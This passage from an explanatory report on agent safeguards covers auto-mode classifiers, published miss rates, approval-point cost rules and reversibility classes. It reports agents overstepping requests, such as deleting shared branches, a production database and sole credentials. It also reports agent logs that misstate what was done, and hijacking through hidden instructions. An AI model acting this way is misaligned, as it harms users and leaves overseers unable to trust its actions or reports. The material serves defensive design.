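Suppose the subscription company applied the same order to refunds, with one rule to ask before every refund and another to allow refunds under $20. The agent would still have to ask before refunding $5, because the "ask" rule comes first. To let the agent make small refunds without asking, the company would have to narrow the "ask" rule. The order is cautious by design, because an exception added later cannot cancel an existing ban.

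A rule that denies an entire tool hides it from the model. Rules about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, are weaker because they match only the wording of the command. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary and recommends adding a sandbox where the restriction must hold.

A command's wording may also reveal too little for a rule that checks only the wording to judge whether the command is safe. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that cleans up a software project and rebuilds it. In one project, the command deletes only temporary files, but in another the same command deletes the source code and its history, because a file in the project defines what "clean" means.

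### How auto mode works

A second model can assess what an action means and whether the user wanted it, which fixed rules cannot do. This is the weakest kind of guardrail because the model may misjudge any given call. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model this way. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

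Anthropic tuned auto mode mainly for two problems: agents that go too far while trying to help, and agents that misunderstand what an action will affect. The user's own "deny" and "ask" rules still apply. Otherwise, a tool call goes through these steps:

1. If the tool is on a fixed list of safe tools, the call runs at once. These tools can read and search files but cannot change anything. Calls that match a user's narrow "allow" rules also run.
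2. If the agent wants to edit a file inside the project, the edit runs without review, because developers can inspect it and reverse it through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that judges the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.
4. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it sees no problem, the action runs.
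5. If it does see a problem, it considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file might contain text designed to mislead the classifier. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious instructions.

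Because of this protection, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the job in a list or made it up. Anthropic tried giving the classifier everything, but it then did worse on a test set of real overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

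More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, weakening security or skipping a required review. The classifier treats anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Anthropic later added "hard denies" for actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request.

An agent can also hand part of its work to another agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives its task where a user's message would normally appear, so a task the user never wanted would look authorized. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case something it read led it to act against the user's wishes. If the classifier finds a problem at that stage, it adds a warning to the results but cannot undo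 actions that have already run.

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. If no user is present, it ends the run. An overnight subscription job could therefore stop partway through the customer list, with some customers on the new plan and others still on the old one.

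### What the classifier misses

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | Quick answer only | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

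The second look removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. If the 0.4% rate applied to the subscription job, the classifier would wrongly block about three of the 800 calls. The 17% rate is about nine of 52 cases, and with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

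The 17% is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed. The later comparison measured the share of sessions flagged for serious unrequested harm, which was 2.4% for auto mode and 6.3% for manual approval. Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10 and counted 7 or above as serious, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode did better than manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

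A classifier can miss one in six overreaching actions and still do better than people who click through prompts, as it did in the experiment with 1,053 testers. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who check every action carefully.

Wu and colleagues found that reviewers do much better when they can see what a command does. They built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that secretly damaged a file, along with a matching version of each in which the tool was harmless. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. That fell to 6.9% when the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox first, shows the reviewer what changed and discards the changes if the reviewer objects.

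Caper's reviewer blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins when it had the report of what had changed and 61.8% when it did not, so it was not simply stricter. The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on a small OpenAI model, so the harm rate may differ with the model Anthropic uses. Caper works only for actions that a sandbox can contain. The subscription company could not use it to try out sending a customer an email, because a sent email cannot be undone.

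### OpenAI's guardrails

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* uses "guardrail" for any automatic check on an agent's input, output or tool use. The check can be a model. OpenAI treats human approval separately, as a pause in the run until someone decides.

When several agents work in a chain, an input guardrail checks only what reaches the first agent, and an output guardrail checks only the final answer. In the subscription job, the input guardrail would check a reasonable request to move 200 customers to a new plan, and the output guardrail would check the agent's report in the morning, after the refunds had gone out. A tool guardrail on refunds would run each time the agent tried to issue one. OpenAI likewise advises developers to put checks next to the tool that makes the change. For cybersecurity work, it also says the system should refuse an action if the reviewer does not respond.

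Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more heavily on its sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that network access is off by default and that the operating system usually confines the agent to the current workspace. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a second agent, instead of the user, judges requests to go beyond those limits. When OpenAI uses Codex internally, it requires the sandbox and asks for approval before the agent can reach an unfamiliar web domain.

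OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. Neither figure measures how many dangerous requests the reviewer catches. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tests happened inside the workspace, where the reviewer would not have seen it.

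Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence about auto mode's effect. The drop in Codex is better evidence that outside limits help, although OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

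### How rules widen with use

Users tend to loosen rules that get in their way. When a user answers a permission prompt for a shell command with "don't ask again", Claude Code usually saves a rule that also applies to future sessions on the same project, so permission given for one task remains in effect after that task ends.

For example, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written very broad "allow" rules by June 2026. About 1.5% had written only narrower rules. Anthropic reports that the share of users with a rule of their own was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

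About 62% of users had also switched off permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command at some point, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of people using Codex internally allowed every command beginning with "python".

These figures show that more users have broad rules, not that each user's rules keep getting broader. But adding a rule is easier than remembering to remove one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent systems and found none with a principled way to tighten permissions again. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules while it is on, but they stay in the settings and apply again when the user switches modes.

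Similarly, PocketOS still had a powerful token on disk long after anyone had thought about what it could do. Tokens that expire reduce this risk, and Railway's newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens.

### "Clean up old branches"

In git, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Developers keep some branches on their own computers and share others through a server. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by name and issued a command to delete them. Deleting shared work is clearly dangerous, but it is unclear from the request whether the user meant the shared branches or only their own.

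Anthropic says auto mode would block this deletion because the request was vague and the action destructive. But it reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a proposed code change tidied up, but has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

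*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests of this kind, many of them deliberately ambiguous. In branch cleanup tasks, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unsafe actions and blocked two of ten safe ones. Across all four task types, it allowed 81.0% of unsafe actions. Some of these were edits inside the project, which auto mode does not review, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review.

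The researchers warn against comparing these results with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. They also tested an early version. Anthropic has since let the classifier check whether a project contains unsaved work before it judges a git command that could discard that work, but this check does not reveal who owns a branch.

Some of the misses probably occur because the classifier does not see the results of tool calls. The agent learns from one of these results which branches exist, and perhaps whose they are, but the classifier has to judge the deletion from the user's request and the command alone.

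Even with more information about the branches, the agent would not know what the user meant by "old". In an example from Qu and colleagues, three of four coding agents asked to tidy up a folder deleted a file that looked like an outdated backup but held the only copy of the company's production credentials. Giving the agent a credential that cannot delete shared branches, or a sandbox that protects certain files, limits the damage from such a misunderstanding, but the agent still has to ask the user what to delete.

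## Approval points: when the agent should stop and ask

An agent that does not know which branches the user considers old can ask. But each question takes someone's time, and people pay less attention as prompts accumulate, so a company has to decide which actions the agent should ask about.

### A rule for placing approval points

Suppose an agent is about to take an action that has probability *p* of being wrong. A wrong action causes a loss *L*, and rollback would remove a share *r* of that loss. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*.

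If the agent asks first, the reviewer catches a wrong action with probability *d*, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *r*) × *L*. Asking also has a cost *c*, which is mainly the reviewer's time. The agent should ask when the loss that the question prevents is greater than its cost:

*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *c*

In the following cases *c* is $1, which pays for one minute of a reviewer who costs $60 an hour.

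| Action | *p* | *d* | *r* | *L* | Loss prevented by asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 1% | 50% | 95% | $200 | $0.05 | No |
| Send a mass email | 1% | 50% | 0 | $20,000 | $100 | Yes |
| Irreversible action, attentive reviewer | 1% | 17% | 0 | $1,000 | $1.70 | Yes |
| The same action, tired reviewer | 1% | 5% | 0 | $1,000 | $0.50 | No |

If the agent asked for approval before every record edit, the company would spend $1 to prevent five cents of loss. Asking before the mass email is worthwhile, even though the reviewer misses half of the errors.

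The last two rows describe the same action, with *d* set to the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers blocked early in a session and then late in one. The exact rates may not carry over to other work, but needless prompts elsewhere can make a useful one worthless. The drawbacks of a prompt therefore include the attention it takes away from later ones.

Even when the agent should not ask under the rule, the action may still be dangerous. In the last row, each action has an expected loss of $10, and a tired reviewer would reduce that by only 50 cents. The company would do better to cut the other prompts, forbid the action or make it reversible. Chen and colleagues recommend in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that agents prefer drafts and trial runs where the task allows. If the agent saves the mass email as a draft, for example, the company has nothing to undo.

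Companies often use a simpler classification. The cloud provider AWS, in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, advises sorting actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, informs an operator about medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. These criteria correspond to *L* and *r* but leave out *d*, so the action in the last row would go to a reviewer who almost never catches the error. AWS does recommend automatically filtering out clear violations first, which would leave reviewers with fewer requests.

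### What the rule leaves out

The rule simplifies an approach that Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and opened the calendar and filled in the details if it was high.

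Horvitz found the two thresholds by comparing, at each probability, the expected values of doing nothing, asking and acting. The thresholds change with the situation. For example, an unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, so LookOut's threshold for opening one is higher.

Horvitz's calculation includes the cost of not doing something the user wanted. The simpler rule omits this cost, but reviewers do sometimes refuse correct actions. If a reviewer refuses a correct action with probability *f*, and each wrong refusal costs *B*, asking costs an additional (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*. In the third case above, a 1% chance of wrongly refusing an action worth $100 adds 99 cents. Asking then costs $1.99 to prevent a loss of $1.70, so it is no longer worthwhile even with an attentive reviewer.

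Horvitz has no separate term for a user who gives the wrong answer. That is reasonable when the system asks whether the user wants to schedule a meeting, but less so when it asks whether a shell command is dangerous. The rule here includes *d* to account for wrong answers.

A company will also rarely know *p* precisely, and *r* is high only if someone notices the error in time. The rule uses averages, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $20,000 like a certain loss of $200, although a small company might survive only the second. It also applies to each action separately, but errors in a workflow often have a common cause.

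### Asking early in a workflow

In the subscription job, one misreading of the refund rule affects all 30 customers who prepaid. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of misreading the rule, the error costs an unrecoverable $100 per customer, and a reviewer catches half of such errors. Asking before the first of these customers' refunds is worth $15, because $3,000 is at stake. Asking before the last is worth 50 cents, because only $100 is still at stake. With *c* at $1, the agent should ask once at the start and not before each refund.

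Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) extended Horvitz's approach to multi-step tasks in *When Should Users Check?* They first watched eight people supervise agents. When the final result was wrong, people usually searched from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

The researchers used this pattern to build a model. Its inputs are the agent's accuracy at each step and the time people need to check its work and search for errors. Frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong, while infrequent checks lead to longer searches and more work to redo. The model works backwards from the last step to find the checks that minimise the total expected time.

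In a test, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. With the model's checks, a task took 229 seconds on average, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds it took when people checked only at the end. Most participants (81%) preferred the extra checks. The checks cut the average time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

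However, every run in this timing comparison contained an error. At the accuracy rates the researchers used, about a third of runs would contain none, and that share would be larger with more reliable agents. Extra checks in those runs would only add time. The model also measures only time, and its checks come after a step has run, which is too late to stop an email from being sent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that high-stakes actions might need a mandatory check, however accurate the agent is.

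### Plans, single actions and finished results

An agent can ask a person to approve its plan, a single action or the finished result. The person only has to approve a plan once, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent has not yet changed anything. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later tool call. In the subscription job, the plan may reveal that the agent misread a refund rule, but not that it later types $860 instead of $86.

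A request to approve that refund would show the wrong amount. A review of the finished work could reveal both errors, but too late to stop the payment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes an approval request made after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Users therefore do not approve everything the agent proposes, but the difference does not show that they catch more errors in plans. They have preferences about how to do a job and may reject a plan to ask for a change, while most commands that need permission are probably routine.

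A rejection rate, *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, combines the wrong actions people catch with the correct ones they refuse. As with commands, someone would have to plant errors in plans to measure how many of them people miss. The 39% does suggest that asking about plans often changes what the agent does next, so the time spent asking is less likely to be wasted.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer, in a study with 48 people and live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies that used plans, but these strategies did not equally improve people's success in stopping such actions once they were visible. Participants' comments suggest that having the controls was not enough, and that they intervened when they recognised that their judgement was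 needed. Plans therefore seem better at preventing errors than at helping people catch them, so a risky step may still need its own approval point.

Finished results are also hard to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent uses a web browser. Magentic-UI lets people edit the agent's plan, asks for approval before irreversible actions and lists every step. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

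In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summary designs, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

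The researchers then built an interface that linked such a list to the full record of steps, and compared it with the standard display. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one, but the study was too small for that difference to be meaningful. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

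The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct ones. That puts *d* at about 54%, close to the 50% in the first two worked cases. But participants spent almost four minutes on each answer, and half of the answers were wrong. At $60 an hour, each of these reviews would cost nearly $4.

### What developers look at and what they approve

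Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Most said they pay more attention to riskier requests. About 77% check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% do the same for unexpected requests. Two-thirds are less likely to approve a request that does not fit the task. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo the action. These habits roughly follow the rule, since an unexpected request is more likely to be wrong and a deletion can cause a larger loss.

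Almost all respondents (98%) were more willing to let an agent read than to grant it other permissions. This is sensible for ordinary files, but the PocketOS deletion was possible only because the agent had read an access token.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how carefully they review an agent's code and how often they approve seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

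The measure is easy to meet, because one type of action out of seven is enough to count. Quick approval can also be reasonable for a familiar action. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Still, careful code review does little to catch harmful actions, because a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code.

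Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines that changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The link may also exist because careful people tend both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because frequent users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

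Among developers, 65% wanted agents to ask before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to ask when the instructions were ambiguous. Developers' most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. An agent told to "clean up old branches" should ask for both reasons, because "old" is ambiguous and deleting branches can destroy work.

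Both surveys rely on self-reports, so they are better evidence of which requests people consider important than of how many errors people catch.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can judge an action only if the request shows what the action will affect, the current state of the target and what will change. In the subscription job, a request for one of the wrong refunds could look like this:

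| | Bare request | Informative request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | issue_refund(4417, 86.00) | Refund $86 to the customer's card |
| Target | Customer 4417 | A customer who prepaid for a year |
| Current state | Not shown | Old features paid for until 30 June |
| Effect | Not shown | The customer loses the old features tonight and receives a confirmation email |
| Recovery | Not shown | Staff can restore the features but cannot recall the email |

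A reviewer who knows the policy can find the mistake in the second version, because a customer who has paid until June should not lose anything tonight. The bare request shows no sign of a problem. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

These facts should come from the billing system, because an agent's account of its work can be wrong. In the first Magentic-UI study, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to a food order. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two items. Zhou and colleagues saw an agent record that it had selected 4 July as a travel date when the screen showed 9 July.

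AWS recommends that an approval request include the proposed action, its likely impact, the history of the run and the agent's reasoning. The reasoning can help a reviewer notice a misunderstanding, but it can also make a wrong action look sensible. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises giving the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it.

A more detailed prompt raises both *d* and *c*. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw the most informative prompt refused 31 percentage points more of the unsafe requests than those who saw a short description, but took 17 seconds longer per decision. At $60 an hour, the extra time costs 28 cents. The longer prompt is worth that cost when the expected loss that rollback cannot remove is more than about 91 cents per action, or $91 per error if 1% of actions are wrong. Half of the requests in the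 experiment were unsafe, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary work.

Reviewers may also need more choices than yes and no. Some of the Magentic-UI participants wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for approval. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a person either confirm an action or change its details before it runs. A reviewer could use the second option to correct the refund without stopping the job.

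The scope of a refusal also needs to be clear. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The developer could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users choose between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out any approach that needs the password.

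### Pausing, time limits and resuming

An approval may take hours, so the software has to be able to stop a run and continue it later. OpenAI's tools for building agents do this in four steps:

1. When the agent requests a tool call that needs approval, the software records the request and does not execute it.
2. The software returns a list of the waiting requests together with the saved state of the run.
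3. The company's application obtains a decision on each request.
4. The application resumes the same run from the saved state.

The application can keep the saved state until the reviewer answers, so the agent does not have to restart the task. But the saved state does not include changes that happen outside the run in the meantime. If a customer cancels while a refund is waiting, the reviewer's answer may no longer be right. The application should therefore recheck the customer's record before issuing the refund, and ask the reviewer again if something relevant has changed. It also has to make sure the resumed run does not repeat actions the agent has already taken.

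AWS warns that without a time limit, an agent may wait indefinitely for a reviewer who is unavailable. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default when the time runs out. It also advises companies to monitor how many requests are waiting and to record who made each decision, when and why.

If the user does not answer, the safe default is usually to treat that as a refusal. In 1999, LookOut's question disappeared if the user did not respond, and the calendar stayed as it was. LookOut waited longer when it estimated that the user was more likely to want the appointment.

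Stopping an agent partway through a workflow can also cause harm. If the subscription run stops after refunding a customer but before changing their access rights, the customer has both the money and the old plan. The company can avoid this by having the agent ask before it makes the first change to each customer's account, and letting one answer cover the billing record, refund, access rights and email.

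The company can also give each customer a separate run, so that one unanswered request does not hold up the others. The agent could then process the 170 ordinary customers overnight and leave the 30 who prepaid until morning, with a single question about how to apply the refund rule to them.

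## Reversibility: what it takes to undo an action

To decide sensibly when an agent should ask for approval, a company needs to know which of the agent's actions it can undo. The strictest definition of reversibility comes from automated planning, a branch of AI in which programs search for sequences of actions that reach a goal. In *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) call an action reversible when other actions can return the world to its state before the action.

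In their model, a state *s* is the set of facts that are currently true, and an action *a* turns it into a new state, *a*[*s*]. The action is uniformly reversible across a set of states if a single sequence of actions, π, undoes it for every state *s* in the set where *a* is possible, so that π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*.

Whether one action undoes another can depend on the state before the first action. Suppose an agent grants a customer access to a feature and later revokes it. This restores the original state only if the customer had no access before. If the customer already had access, the grant changed nothing, and revoking it removes access they had from the start. Without a record of the earlier state, the agent cannot tell whether revoking access would undo its action or cause new damage.

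### Reversible for whom, and for how long

Whether an action is reversible also depends on who is trying to reverse it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an effect reversible if the software running the agent holds a recent snapshot, or saved copy, of the affected object and can restore it without outside coordination. By this standard, deleting a file from a remote store that the software does not control is irreversible, even if the store's owner has a backup. In the PocketOS case, Crane, the customer, could not restore the deleted database himself, but Railway, the provider, could.

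The undo window is the time after an action during which someone can still roll it back without excessive effort or harm. It may close because a backup expires, the agent loses a permission, or other people start to rely on the result. For example, once a company has sent an invoice based on a wrong billing record, correcting the record no longer undoes the whole error.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, point out that software can always roll back an agent's context by cutting text from it, but can only sometimes roll back the state of the outside world. *L3M* (2026), a design for agent software, has an "agent-reversible" class for effects that people or other systems may already have seen by the time the software restores the agent's own state.

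### Gray's "real" actions

Database engineers met the same problem decades earlier. They group actions into transactions, which either take effect as a whole or not at all. A transaction commits when its effects become permanent, and aborts when the system removes them. The computer scientist Jim Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, divided the actions in a transaction into three kinds:

- Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need undoing.
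- Protected actions, such as changing a database record, are ones the system can undo and must undo if the transaction aborts.
- Real actions, such as dispensing cash, are ones nobody can undo.

To undo protected actions, a database can keep a log of the old values. Gray compares this log to the string that Theseus unwound on his way into the Labyrinth. Theseus could follow the string back to the entrance, but the Minotaur he had killed stayed dead. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, Gray gave drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile as examples of actions that can't be undone.

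Gray also counts the commit as a real action. Before a payroll transaction commits, the database can remove an incorrect payment as if it had never existed. After the commit, the company can correct an underpayment only by paying the difference, which Gray calls a compensating transaction.

An action is harder to undo once others have seen its result. If a second transaction reads the first one's unfinished changes and acts on them, undoing the first means undoing the second as well, and the second may already have committed. Databases therefore hide a transaction's changes from other transactions until it commits, and also delay actions that affect the outside world until then.

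An agent that works through outside services often has neither protection. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) note in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that the agent's effects may become visible before the workflow is finished. But the company can still use Gray's delay. If the subscription agent had queued its emails, and staff had found the wrong refunds before releasing the emails, the 30 mistaken ones would not have gone out.

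### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) defines five classes of agent tool calls. The classes are based on what the agent could recover with its existing permissions and tools, assuming the call succeeds as requested.

| Class | Definition | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes, within the stated limits of what counts as an effect | Act alone |
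| R1: restorable | A record of the prior state exists, the agent can write it back, and nobody outside has observed the change | Act, then notify |
| R2: compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent state, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unlimited effort; this class also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical objects | Ask each time |
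| R4: irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or any other result that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without explicit authorization |

R1 is the class for exact restoration, which has three requirements:

1. A full record of the prior state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The agent must already be able to write that state back without another person's help.
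3. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can preserve a customer's old billing details, but it does not give the agent permission to restore them or prevent the customer from seeing the wrong ones. Only R1 meets the strict definition of a reversible change. R2 allows some effects to remain, such as a cancellation fee.

If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. Calls that the software does not recognise count as R4. A company can lower a class for its own systems if it records the reason, for example that it copies every private file before the agent edits it. If the copy fails, the original class applies. A company can never lower the class of a disclosure.

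### Classifying the subscription job

Each customer in the subscription job is affected by four actions, which would probably fall into these classes:

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the billing record | R1 | The agent can write back a saved copy, provided that no customer or outside service has seen or used the new record |
| Issue a refund | R2 or R3 | The company may be able to deduct an excess refund from the next bill (R2), or may need the customer to return it (R3) |
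| Change access rights | R3 | The classification puts all access changes here, even if one call would restore the features |
| Send an email | R4 | Nobody can make the customer forget what it said |

Customers would not get back the hours they spent without the features, even though the agent could switch them back on in seconds. This is a reason to class the access rights as R3, which may otherwise seem too strict. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines actions that need human help to recover with whole categories, such as access, that they consider sensitive.

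*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* also treats sending an email as irreversible, but Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the agent can send a correction. Zhai and colleagues ask whether the final result is acceptable to the user, whereas Waghmare and Sufi ask whether anyone can take the information back. A quick correction might be enough for the 30 mistaken confirmations, but not for an email containing another customer's bank details. Treating every email as R4 is safer when the software cannot judge the contents, but then someone has to authorize all 200.

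### Hard cases

If an agent deletes a message that people have already read, the channel looks as it did before, but the readers still know what it said. Trofimov and Novikov use the term "phantom compensation" for cases where someone cancels an effect but an outsider's reaction to it remains. In their example, a supplier acts on a company's offer, which the company then withdraws. The company can't control the supplier's reaction, so it can only prevent the problem by controlling who sees the offer and when.

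Waghmare and Sufi put messages to outsiders in R4 even if the agent can delete them. But when a notification is only a side effect, they classify the action by the change itself. An edit to a shared document could therefore count as R1 even if it triggers an automatic email to the document's followers. They admit that a reviewer who counted every notification might choose a higher class.

A refund can also leave effects behind. Suppose an agent charges a customer twice and refunds the second charge the next day. The customer's balance is correct again, but in the meantime they may have missed another payment or cancelled their subscription. The charge belongs in R2 only if the company has a refund tool and knows that the remaining effects are small and predictable.

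If an agent posts a password publicly, the company can change the password so that the old one stops working, but this does not undo anything a stranger has already done with the old password. A company cannot replace a leaked medical record, and a backup does not help because it only restores lost data.

Some actions only look harmless. A database query that starts with SELECT, the standard command for reading data, can also call a function that changes or deletes data, so a rule that allows every such query is unsafe. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend allowing specific harmless queries instead of looking for dangerous words. An AI assistant made a similar mistake during their review when it suggested R0 for a browser search tool, missing an option that writes the results to a file.

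Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" for actions that leave the world unchanged, such as database queries, but their formula requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. That condition is too weak to exclude deleting a file, which removes the file the first time and changes nothing the second. Trofimov and Novikov treat whether an action can be safely repeated and whether it can be undone as separate properties, and argue that a single scale from reversible to irreversible is too coarse to capture both.

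### How tool makers label their tools

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software. They put 333 tools in R0 (read-only), 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4 (irreversible). R4 therefore includes more than half of the 203 tools that do more than read.

This is compatible with the much lower share of irreversible calls in Anthropic's study (0.8%), because agents may rarely use the irreversible tools. Waghmare and Sufi also rate each tool by its broadest possible effect, and they describe their ratings as drafts.

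Model Context Protocol (2026) has its own labels, which let tool makers state whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it interacts with the outside world. If a label is missing, the default is the riskier answer. None of the labels covers whether anyone can undo the action. A tool that sends email destroys nothing, so its maker could correctly label it non-destructive. The labels are also only hints, since a tool labeled read-only can still delete files.

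Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could make the comparison. The converted class differed from their own rating for 118 tools, about a quarter. It was higher for 85 of these and lower for 33. Some disagreement was inevitable because no combination of labels converts to R2.

If a company requires approval at R2 and above, using the labels instead of the ratings would change the decision for 61 tools. Under the labels, 20 tools that the ratings put at R2 or above would run without approval, and 41 that the ratings put below R2 would need it. Ten of the 20 were labelled read-only but rated R4. Both the labels and the ratings are judgements, and an independent check might find errors in either.

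Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers and found that 26% had no labels. One publisher, which had labelled all of its tools, accounted for 45% of the total. Among the rest, 47% had no labels.

### A replay of recorded runs

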